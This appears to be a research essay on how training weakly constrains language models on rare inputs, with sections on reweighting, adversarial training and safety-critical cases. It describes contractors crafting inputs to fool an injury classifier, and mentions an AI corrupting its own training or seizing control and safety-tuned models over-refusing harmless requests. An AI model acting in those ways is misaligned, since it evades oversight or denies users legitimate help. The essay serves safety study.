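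The frequency of the task also mattered. Shifting letters by 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as shifting them by 12, and in one example GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13 but produced a different, fluent sentence when it was 12. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when multiplying the same number by 7/5 and adding 31. The two calculations are equally difficult, but only the first is common on the web.

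A bias toward probable text could interfere with a task that has only one right answer. Suppose that a model's partial decoding of a message favors the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as likely to appear in ordinary text. If the model combines the two, it will favor the wrong sentence by 50 to 1. If it instead decodes the message letter by letter, and the evidence for the correct sentence rises to a million to one, it will favor the correct sentence by 1,000 to 1. Better computation can therefore outweigh the bias, even though the bias remains.

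In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly closed. For example, o1-preview correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

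Some of this apparent equality came from tests that were too easy to reveal a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Even where its accuracy was nearly the same on the common and rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, it used far more tokens on the rare ones, so it may have needed more computation to do as well.

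Computation can almost completely fix some errors of skill, such as miscounting letters. In one test that Kalai and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so the errors come from the method rather than a missing fact. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. The test used only five items, and two Claude models made no errors in either condition.

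Rare words can also make a familiar skill less reliable. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, using words that ranged from common to very rare. On one passive construction, seven models' average accuracy fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On some other constructions, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The study attributes these effects to an interaction between rare words and the particular construction, rather than a simple loss of grammatical knowledge. Badhe and colleagues cite a similar result for dialect, in which models often failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardized English.

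Facts and skills are therefore harder to separate than the birthday and cipher examples suggest. In a study of rare diseases that Badhe and colleagues cite, open models missed about 60% of the diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs and symptoms. Diagnosis requires reasoning, but also knowledge of what the disease looks like, and a model that lacks that knowledge can't make up for it by reasoning for longer.

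### What search and tools change

Retrieval software supplies missing facts by searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained each answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual relationship with frequency reversed, and the models became slightly better on questions with fewer relevant training documents, as people had been.

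Searching for information can make answers worse when it returns the wrong passage. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top passage from a search of Wikipedia. This corrected its answer on 17% of PopQA questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases that improved and only 14% of those that got worse. Most of the harm was on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer. A system that searched only when the question was about a less popular subject scored 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points better than the best system without this rule.

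Neural search software also does worse on rare subjects. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Contriever, a widely used system that represents questions and passages as lists of numbers and looks for close matches. For frequent subjects in PopQA, at least one of its top ten passages contained the answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 52.3% for rare, or long-tail, subjects. BM25, an older method that matches words, reached 62.6% on the long-tail subjects. They then trained Contriever on about 22,000 additional questions about less popular subjects, chosen because the system could represent them well, and its long-tail score rose to 74.5%.

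A system that can search depends less on how often its training data repeated a fact, since one accessible document may be enough. But search doesn't change how the system behaves when it answers without searching, so it has to search when its own answer would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing. Finding a document also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters. For such errors, McCoy and colleagues suggest components that run ordinary computer code, which would calculate the answer without being influenced by how probable the text is.

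### How the three views fare

Models have been less accurate on rarer facts in every study that measured this, from the open models of 2022 to the leading models of 2026. This is the direction the weak-constraint claim implies, and it fits the prediction that networks learn common skills before rare ones. But the claim doesn't specify how rare a fact must be before accuracy becomes poor, and that threshold has moved far toward rarer facts. A model with 400 billion parameters may easily recall a fact that is too rare for one with 2 billion.

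The view that large networks learn rare examples anyway better explains the effect of model size, but the evidence doesn't show that one occurrence is usually enough. Even the largest BLOOM model correctly answered only a quarter of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data. This result shows a limit on what pretraining achieves at a given model size. It doesn't refute Feldman's theory, because that model had far less capacity per training token than the image classifiers in his experiments had per image.

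Much of language models' success on rare skills comes from what they learned on common inputs. For example, a model can decode an unusual cipher with steps it learned elsewhere. Common inputs also shape many errors. When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it has still learned the general form of the answer, so it gives a plausible but wrong date. When a cipher is difficult, it may output a sentence that is more probable than the correct one. Training on common inputs can therefore largely determine behavior on rare ones without making it correct.

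These findings rest on estimates of frequency, which are indirect for most leading models because companies rarely disclose their training data. Kandpal and colleagues estimated document counts for GPT-3 from a smaller public corpus, Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views, and Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection. Some evidence supports using such substitutes. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

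However, researchers can't tell from public counts how a developer filtered, repeated or reweighted the text, or what synthetic data it added. A fact that is rare on the web may be common in a particular model's training data. If accuracy depends only weakly on public frequency, the model may have learned rare facts well, or the public count may be a poor guide to its training data. Researchers can tell which by counting directly only for models with open data, such as the Olmo family. The larger of the two Olmo models that Pan and colleagues tested gave complete answers to 15% of their questions, less than a third of Kimi K3's score.

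## Does giving rare inputs more weight change what a model learns?

Models are less accurate on rarer inputs, so a developer might improve a model's behavior on those inputs by giving them more weight in training, which researchers call reweighting. How well this works depends mostly on whether the model still makes errors on its training data when training stops. A network that fits every training example can end up nearly the same whatever the weights, but if a model can't fit them all, the weights help determine which ones it gets wrong.

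### Four ways to change the weights

Loss weighting multiplies the loss on each kind of input by a chosen number wₖ:

L_w(θ) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ Lₖ(θ)

If the developer wants the model to do well on data with different shares qₖ, the right weight is wₖ = qₖ/pₖ. The pₖ then cancels, and the objective becomes Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ). This is called importance weighting. A kind of input that makes up one in a million examples needs a weight of 10,000 to count as 1% of the data.

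Oversampling changes the batches and leaves the loss alone. The software draws kind k with probability qₖ instead of pₖ, so the expected loss is again

L_q(θ) = Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ)

Both methods give the same average gradient, but individual steps differ. With loss weighting, the one-in-a-million kind still appears once in a million examples, and its gradient is then 10,000 times its usual size. With oversampling, it appears once in a hundred examples with its usual gradient. The average squared size of its contribution to the gradient is therefore 10,000 times larger under loss weighting, which makes training much noisier. Under either method, if the data contain only four examples of a kind, the model still has only those four to learn from.

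Worst-group training minimizes the loss on whichever kind the model currently handles worst:

L_worst(θ) = maxₖ Lₖ(θ)

This objective doesn't depend on how often each group appears. In the trick-question example, where the expected loss was lowest at t = 0.999, the worst-group loss is lowest at t = 0.5. The squared error there is 0.25 on both kinds of question, so answers to trick questions improve while answers to ordinary ones get worse. Worst-group training also requires someone to define the groups and label each example with its group.

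Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, do without groups and minimize the largest loss on any single training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

L_max(θ) = maxᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Parameters that give zero loss on every training example minimize both the average loss and the maximum loss. The two objectives differ when training doesn't reach zero loss. A classifier with an average error of 0.1% may be wrong on every example of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a classifier with a maximum error below 1 makes no mistakes on the training set.

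To minimize the maximum loss on any training example, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler set up a game between two algorithms. One adjusts the model, and the other adjusts the probability of drawing each example to make the model's loss as high as possible. Half the draws are uniform over the training set, so that every example is checked from time to time. The other half favor examples on which the model recently did badly. The time needed to choose an example grows only with the logarithm of the training set's size.

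Their small classification problem shows how much this can matter. The model has two parameters, u and v, and answers "yes" to an input (x₁, x₂) when ux₁ + vx₂ is positive. Common "yes" inputs are (0.01, 1), rare ones are (0.01, −0.02), and the "no" inputs are the negatives of these. Setting u = 1 and v = 0 classifies every input correctly. The perceptron rule changes the parameters only after a mistake, by adding the misclassified "yes" input or subtracting the misclassified "no" input. The first training example is almost certainly a common one and sets the parameters to (0.01, 1), which gets every common input right and every rare one wrong. Each mistake on a rare input then changes the parameters by (0.01, −0.02), so the model must make 40 such mistakes before it gets the rare inputs right.

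If rare inputs make up one example in a thousand, a model has to see about 40,000 examples to make 40 mistakes on them. If a sampler drew rare inputs half the time, the model would need to see only about 80. The training set would need only one rare input, because in this problem a model that gets one right gets all of them right. Real data are seldom this simple, but the problem shows that a few rare examples can be enough if training forces the model to fit them.

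Fitting every example is a weakness when some labels are wrong. A single mislabeled example can make the solution meaningless, because training will distort everything else to fit it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler propose more robust versions of the method for data with such outliers. As in Feldman's account of memorization, a rare example and an error are hard to tell apart when each appears only once.

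### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether loss weights change the network that training eventually produces. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, and counted how many test images each network labeled as dogs.

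The weights had a large effect early in training, but it shrank with each pass through the data. After 1,000 passes, there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of images labeled as dogs. The networks also came to agree about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which slightly raised their agreement, but the comparison still suggests that a 256-fold weight mattered no more than the random seed.

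The result held for other pairs of classes, for networks trained with Adam, and when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. It also held for BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But under the most extreme weights, BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four, so training would ordinarily stop while the weights still had an effect.

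L2 regularization, which prevents overfitting by penalizing large parameter values, restored part of the influence of the weights assigned to inputs. Dropout, another common technique for preventing overfitting, switches off random units during training and did not restore that influence. The weights also kept some influence in a deeper network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, but lost it when the researchers removed the normalization, for reasons they couldn't fully explain.

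Removing examples had a lasting effect, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the trained networks favored the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This is probably partly because discarding dog photographs removes information about what dogs look like that weighting the remaining ones cannot replace.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with weights up to 128:1 and three random seeds. The effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. Weighting again failed to correct for an imbalanced training set, even with L2 regularization.

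### Why the weights fade

The explanation depends on the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a classifier gives each training example a score s that is positive when the label is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is close to e^(−s) once s is more than about 2. If the example has a weight w, its loss is

w·e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the score. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5.

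Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss just by becoming more confident. Doubling all the scores reduces every term of the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters, and the scores grow without limit. A difference of 5.5 matters a good deal when typical scores are around 10 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

Take a classifier that has to place a boundary b between a "no" example at position 0 and a "yes" example at position 1. Its steepness a sets how fast the score grows with distance from the boundary. The "no" example has a score of ab and the "yes" example has a score of a(1 − b). If the "yes" example has a weight of w, the total loss is about

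w·e^(−a(1 − b)) + e^(−ab)

and for a given steepness it is lowest at

b = 1/2 − ln w/(2a)

With a weight of 256, the best boundary is at 0.22 when a = 10, at 0.47 when a = 100, and at 0.497 when a = 1,000. The weight pushes the boundary away from the favored example at first, but the boundary returns to the middle as the steepness a grows. The middle is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and it depends only on the examples' positions.

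L2 regularization keeps the steepness from growing without limit, so the boundary stops short of the middle. Dropout doesn't penalize large parameters, which explains why it failed to preserve the effect of weighting. But with L2 regularization, the influence of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that produces the desired weighting.

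Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution for linear classifiers, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the result to weighted losses. If a linear classifier can separate the data, the distance between its direction after t steps and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

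(ln n + D + M) / (γ ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set that puts most weight on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly training approaches the limit but not the limit itself.

Convergence is also very slow. Halving this bound requires doubling ln t, so if reaching its current value took a thousand steps, halving it takes a million in total. The bound is only an upper limit on the distance, but the slow rate is consistent with the hundred passes that BERT needed. A weight may therefore have a large effect at the point where a developer stops training, even if it would have none after infinite training.

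If no linear classifier can separate the data, however, the weights determine the solution on the part that can't be separated, as Xu and colleagues prove for linear models. The classifier must make some errors, and the weights set how much each one adds to the loss. Vo observed the same thing with two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 passes through the data, a linear classifier still favored the class with more weight, but a small neural network, which could separate the crescents, did not.

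Changing the shape of the loss can also keep the effect of weighting from fading. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues trace the fading to losses that fall exponentially and show that losses with a slower, polynomial decline keep the effect. If the loss in the boundary example were 1/s instead of e^(−s), the best boundary would be at 1/(1 + √w), or about 0.06 for a weight of 256, however steep the classifier becomes.

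### When every group fits but one generalizes badly

Worst-group training targets the neglected group directly, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that it avoids the problem only with extra regularization. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network could do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

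Large networks fitted all the training images under both methods, so the average loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero, and worst-group training had almost nothing left to improve. The networks did poorly on rare groups because they generalized badly to new examples. A network that uses the background to classify most birds can memorize the 56 exceptions and still misclassify a new waterbird on land. Combining worst-group training with a much stronger L2 penalty or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high.

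Later work narrowed the conditions under which reweighting beats average-loss training. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues found that giving more weight to the minority group failed in very large networks, whereas discarding most of the majority group worked. With fewer common examples, relying on the background no longer spares the network much memorization. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently large models, a broad class of reweighting methods, including worst-group training, reaches nearly the same solution as average-loss training. This holds even with a regularization penalty, if the penalty is too small to affect training accuracy much. Reweighting is therefore most likely to help when a strong penalty, early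 stopping or limited capacity keeps the model from fitting all the training data.

### Weights in language-model training

Pretraining a language model is much closer to the case in which weights matter. The model sees most of the text about once, and its loss stays well above zero because the same opening words can often continue in several ways. Even a perfect model therefore can't separate the data as an image classifier can.

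Giving more weight to one kind of prompt can make a language model use more of its capacity and training time on those prompts. In the earlier example of a model with a separate parameter f for trick questions and a penalty c on using it, a weight of w on those questions changes the best value of f from ε/(ε + c) to wε/(wε + c). With ε = 0.000001 and c = 0.001, the model makes 0.1% of the correction without a weight, half of it with a weight of 1,000 and 99% of it with a weight of 100,000. If c were zero, it would make the whole correction at any positive weight.

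Weighting documents can also change the ideal probabilities for a prompt, if the weights favor some continuations over others. Suppose "yes" follows a prompt 70% of the time, and the developer doubles the weight of the documents where it does. The ideal probability of "yes" becomes 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 82%. Unlike the extra capacity, this change persists in a model of unlimited size, because the weighting changes the distribution the model is trained to match.

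Huang and colleagues used invented tasks to show that a task's share of the training text matters at a given model size. Chess can be used to test the effect of frequencies that occur naturally. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict how good each move is according to a strong chess program. Positions near the start of the game recur constantly in real games, while most later positions are nearly unique.

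They removed duplicate positions and trained a network on the rest, sampled with equal probability. They trained another network on the same positions at their natural frequencies. The first network did significantly better on chess puzzles and on a test set without duplicates. They suspect that the greater variety of positions explains the gain. Both tests favor unusual positions, so the experiment doesn't show that equal sampling is best for every use. But the sampling frequencies clearly affected the finished network when training lasted only a few passes over the data.

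*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, offers a more direct comparison for language models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned answers, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well lowered it from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. Because the added documents were newly written, the experiment changed the content of the data as well as the weight of an existing kind.

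Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments, because its datasets are small and a large model may come to fit them almost perfectly. The theory predicts that the effect of the example weights will fade if training continues long enough, but developers typically stop after a few passes, and oversampling at this stage does have visible effects. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that making a few hundred safety examples about 3% of the fine-tuning data substantially improved an open model's responses to harmful requests. With too many safety examples, the model also refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This is the language-model counterpart of moving t from 0.999 to 0.5. The model had not learned to tell the two kinds of request apart reliably, so giving one kind more weight made its responses to the other worse.

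### Searching for inputs that cause failures

All of these methods assume that the training set already contains the rare kind of input and, except for largest-loss training, that the developer can identify it. In adversarial training, a person or a program instead searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developer adds them to the training data. The model then trains on these failures far more often than it would encounter them by chance.

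*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an idealized training procedure for preventing events so bad that even one is unacceptable. It assumes that during training, an overseer can judge whether any record of the system's behavior is catastrophic. Before each real use, the developer runs the system in every possible environment. Whenever the overseer finds a catastrophe, the developer adds the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. If the system can learn a safe way of acting, the search eventually finds no more catastrophes. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially, so the search is impossible in practice. Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for catastrophes instead, but warns that this approach has serious problems and probably won't work on its own.

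Ryan Carey, working from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, calculated how much a good search could save in *Online Learning 2* (2016). A learner must choose one of K policies (rules for acting) after trying them on various inputs. On an input x, policy i earns a reward R(x, i) of at most b and carries a risk of catastrophe C(x, i). Its payoff is

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ

where τ is the tolerance for risk. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million points. Testing the policies on ordinary inputs takes a number of trials proportional to

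K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²

to find a policy within ε of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The term 1/τ makes this enormous, because dangerous inputs are rare and the learner has to wait for them.

Suppose instead that the learner has a guess at which inputs are dangerous for each policy. It samples from that guess and corrects for the oversampling by multiplying each risk by the ratio of the input's natural frequency to its frequency in the guess. It also caps the resulting penalty. If the guess never understates the share of any dangerous input by more than a factor of a, the required number of trials is proportional to

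K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²

With *b* = 1, *ε* = 0.1, *a* = 100 and *τ* = one in a million, this is about 80 million times fewer trials. In a comment under *Online Learning 2*, one of the people behind the result says the squared dependence on *a* is almost certainly unnecessary.

The saving depends on the guess. If the guess gives a dangerous input no probability, the condition fails for every value of a and the guarantee no longer holds. Carey acknowledges that finding a guess that works for every policy and every input may be very difficult. The result also requires at least one policy that never causes a catastrophe, a known distribution of inputs in use, and a training phase in which catastrophes do no harm. The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, describes the model as oversimplified partly because the learner's examples come from a fixed distribution.

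### Training a classifier to catch injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a language model at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A 2.7-billion-parameter generator took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a 304-million-parameter classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Redwood's later account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says the original aim was a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell.

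The classifier started with 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction, about 10% of which contained injuries. The team chose prompts likely to lead to injuries because ordinary stories contained fewer. They also oversampled the injurious examples by up to five times, which improved performance in a preliminary experiment, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Contractors then wrote examples that contained injuries but fooled the classifier. GPT-3 paraphrased many of them, and other contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The team trained new classifiers on these examples, which replaced ordinary ones so that the training set stayed the same size. In the final version, about 11% of the training examples came from these attacks.

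Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Later classifiers also resisted most attacks designed for earlier ones, while attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. So most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start, and training on known failures had created few new ones.

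The team could not measure any improvement on ordinary stories. Of about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any example they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which meant discarding about a quarter of harmless examples. Human raters judged the remaining sentences to be about as good as unfiltered ones, so the strictness did little harm on this task. It might do much more harm where few alternative answers are acceptable.

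The original classifier missed two in 100,000 examples, so someone checking ordinary stories would need to read about 50,000 to find one failure. With the tool, finding one took 13 minutes. The tool also found different failures than random sampling would, because contractors could write any text, including sentences that the generator would seldom or never produce. Adversarial training therefore did more than reweight the kinds of input that the classifier would encounter in use.

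What the classifier learned also depended on who searched for its failures. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. In the worst example from a sample against the original classifier, a character had clearly lost a hand, while the worst one against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Members of the research team attacked the final models with the same tool but different strategies, and found more blatant failures involving direct injury, which the contractors' examples had not trained the classifier to catch.

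## Are safety-critical cases rare inputs?

Reweighting and adversarial training can improve a model's behavior on a rare kind of input once the developer knows which kind to add. How much it matters for safety that training weakly constrains behavior on rare inputs therefore depends on how often dangerous cases come up, and "rare" can mean several things. A case may be rare among the requests a system receives or in the data the developer trains on. Or the input may be ordinary and the harm rare, because a mistake does damage only in special circumstances.

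Safety-critical cases are not always rare inputs. Conversations with suicidal users are a small share of a chatbot's traffic, but a developer can write thousands of them for fine-tuning. A coding agent may receive a badly specified task every day but do damage only when it also has internet access.

### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, who proposed the search for catastrophes described above, has also set out conditions under which rare failures would matter little. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behavior over a long period matters. In such a situation, the developer keeps collecting data and retraining, and nothing irreversible can happen before the next retraining. A situation is not low-stakes if, for example, an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or take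 control away from people.

The argument compares the system with one that always makes the right decision. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at decision t and makes every later decision correctly. If y*ₜ is the right output and yₜ is the actual one, the loss from decision t is

Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)

Let r be the largest value this loss can take. Uₜ(yₜ) is calculated on the assumption that decision t + 1 will be correct, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). Neighboring terms therefore cancel when all the losses are added, leaving the total gap between the actual system and the perfect one.

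That sum grows slowly if the developer trains on decisions as they arise. Suppose the loss is convex, which means roughly that training has a single valley to descend into. A standard result for gradient descent says that the total excess loss over T decisions is then at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Here η is the step size, D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G is the largest possible gradient. Small steps make the first term large because the model takes a long time to reach the best parameters, while large steps make the second term large because each one can overshoot. The sum is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T.

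Christiano's bound has the same dependence on T. It is of order

r·k·√T

where k is the retraining delay, the number of decisions that pass before a model trained on a given decision is ready to use. With r = k = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 100, leaving aside a constant factor. The system could lose at most 10,000, so the guarantee limits the loss to about 1% of what is at stake. The delay matters a good deal. With k = 100, the bound rises to 10,000 and guarantees nothing, although over a million decisions it would fall back to 10% of the stakes.

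In this setting, training could constrain behavior on rare inputs only weakly without causing much harm. If a kind of input makes up one in 10,000 decisions and the loss on each decision is at most 1, a model that always fails on that kind adds at most 0.0001 to its average loss per decision. Frequency is then a fair measure of importance. If a rare kind becomes common, the system makes mistakes until retraining corrects them.

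The bound isn't proven for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Christiano argues that difficulty in training would hold back the ideal system too, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. He also assumes that the developer can score each decision accurately. If the scores are wrong, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands, even though no single decision matters much. That danger comes from the objective and has little to do with rare inputs.

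### When one decision outweighs the rest

Suppose one of the 10,000 decisions can cause a loss of 10,000, while each of the others can still cause a loss of at most 1. The system can then lose at most about 20,000. But r has to cover the worst decision, so the bound rises to 10,000 × 1 × 100, or one million. This is 50 times the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

A tighter formula wouldn't help, because a system facing the high-stakes decision for the first time has no earlier mistake of that kind to learn from, and retraining after a mistake would be too late to prevent the harm. The expected loss gives the decision a weight of one in 10,000, although the decision accounts for half of the possible harm. A developer could weight each kind of input by its frequency times the harm it can do, but only after recognizing the dangerous kind and finding examples of it.

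Christiano treats such cases as a separate problem of avoiding catastrophes. One of his examples is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He judges a learning method by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if none occurs. Averaging the two would hide the difference between a slightly less useful system and one that occasionally kills someone.

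By his definition, a catastrophe occurs only when the system makes a terrible decision in a situation that people could reasonably expect it to handle. If the definition didn't require a terrible decision, no training could succeed, because an environment that can do anything can cause a disaster whatever the system does.

High-stakes cases aren't necessarily rare. A system that only approves large bank transfers makes high-stakes decisions all day, and ordinary training gives them full weight. The claim that training only weakly constrains behavior on rare inputs matters for safety when high-stakes cases are also rare, and driving is a well-studied example.

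### Dangerous moments on the road

Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. Some commentators want automated vehicles to be up to 100 times safer, which would mean about one fatality in 10 billion miles. In 2021, people took over from the automated vehicles being tested in California about once every 50,000 miles. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that the rarity of fatal crashes, combined with the enormous variety of driving situations, is the root cause of why automated vehicles are hard to make safe.

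The "curse of rarity" is partly a shortage of data, since most miles driven contain almost no information about crashes. Liu and Feng also point to gradient noise, which makes learning hard even when the data contain enough dangerous events.

Suppose each recorded moment of driving contributes +1 or −1 to the gradient for some parameter. In ordinary driving the two are equally likely, so they cancel on average. In dangerous moments, which make up one in a million, the contribution is always +1. The true average gradient is therefore one millionth, but each contribution has a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging over n moments reduces the standard deviation to about 1/√n, so estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about 10¹⁴ moments.

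If the software can recognize ordinary moments and set their contributions to zero, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation of a contribution falls to about 0.001. An estimate of the same accuracy then takes about 100 million moments, of which about 100 are dangerous. This reduces the number of moments needed by a factor of a million, the inverse of the dangerous events' frequency.

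Liu and Feng prove a general version. If ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, ignoring them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the average squared gradient is also the same for ordinary and dangerous examples, ignoring the ordinary ones divides the variance by at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of dangerous events. Liu and Feng expect this second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. As a model masters ordinary driving, its gradients on ordinary examples shrink, and the noise they add should shrink too. The curse may therefore be weaker late in training than the theorem suggests.

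Dangerous examples are hard to recognize. Liu and Feng warn that crash data alone wouldn't be enough, because the model also needs near misses to learn which actions avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, since the danger may begin only when another driver does something unexpected.

Predicting danger is similarly difficult. A predictor that raises too many alarms makes a vehicle overcautious, while one that misses an event could lead to a death. Research on imbalanced image data has mostly dealt with common classes about 100 times as frequent as rare ones, but in driving the ratio can be a million to one. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a predictor in stages, with dangerous events making up a larger share of the data at each stage.

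The claim that training only weakly constrains behavior on rare inputs therefore fits driving well, as long as a developer trains on ordinary driving data in which each situation appears as often as it does on the road. Researchers in the field treat this as a reason to change how often those situations appear in the data.

### Sensitive conversations with a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent large numbers of people.

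| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) |

For suicide, the user count includes only people with explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

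The estimates are uncertain because detecting rare conversations is difficult. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Among a million messages, about 100 would be real cases, and the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 others. Only about one flagged message in a hundred would be real, so counting flags would overestimate the frequency about a hundredfold. OpenAI acknowledges the tradeoff between catching real cases and wrongly flagging others, and says that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

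Even so, these inputs are much less rare than fatal crashes. The Olmo 3 team reused a fine-tuning set of 1.45 million examples. A set of that many conversations would contain about 145 showing signs of psychosis or mania and about 725 showing signs of suicidal thoughts if it had the same proportions as ChatGPT's messages. Those are small numbers, but a few hundred safety examples were enough to change an open model's behavior in experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, although they made up a much larger share of the training data.

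A bad response can cause grave and irreversible harm, so average response quality over all messages is a poor measure of safety. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the people in the second row, 12,000 people a week would get a bad response, but its average response quality would barely change.

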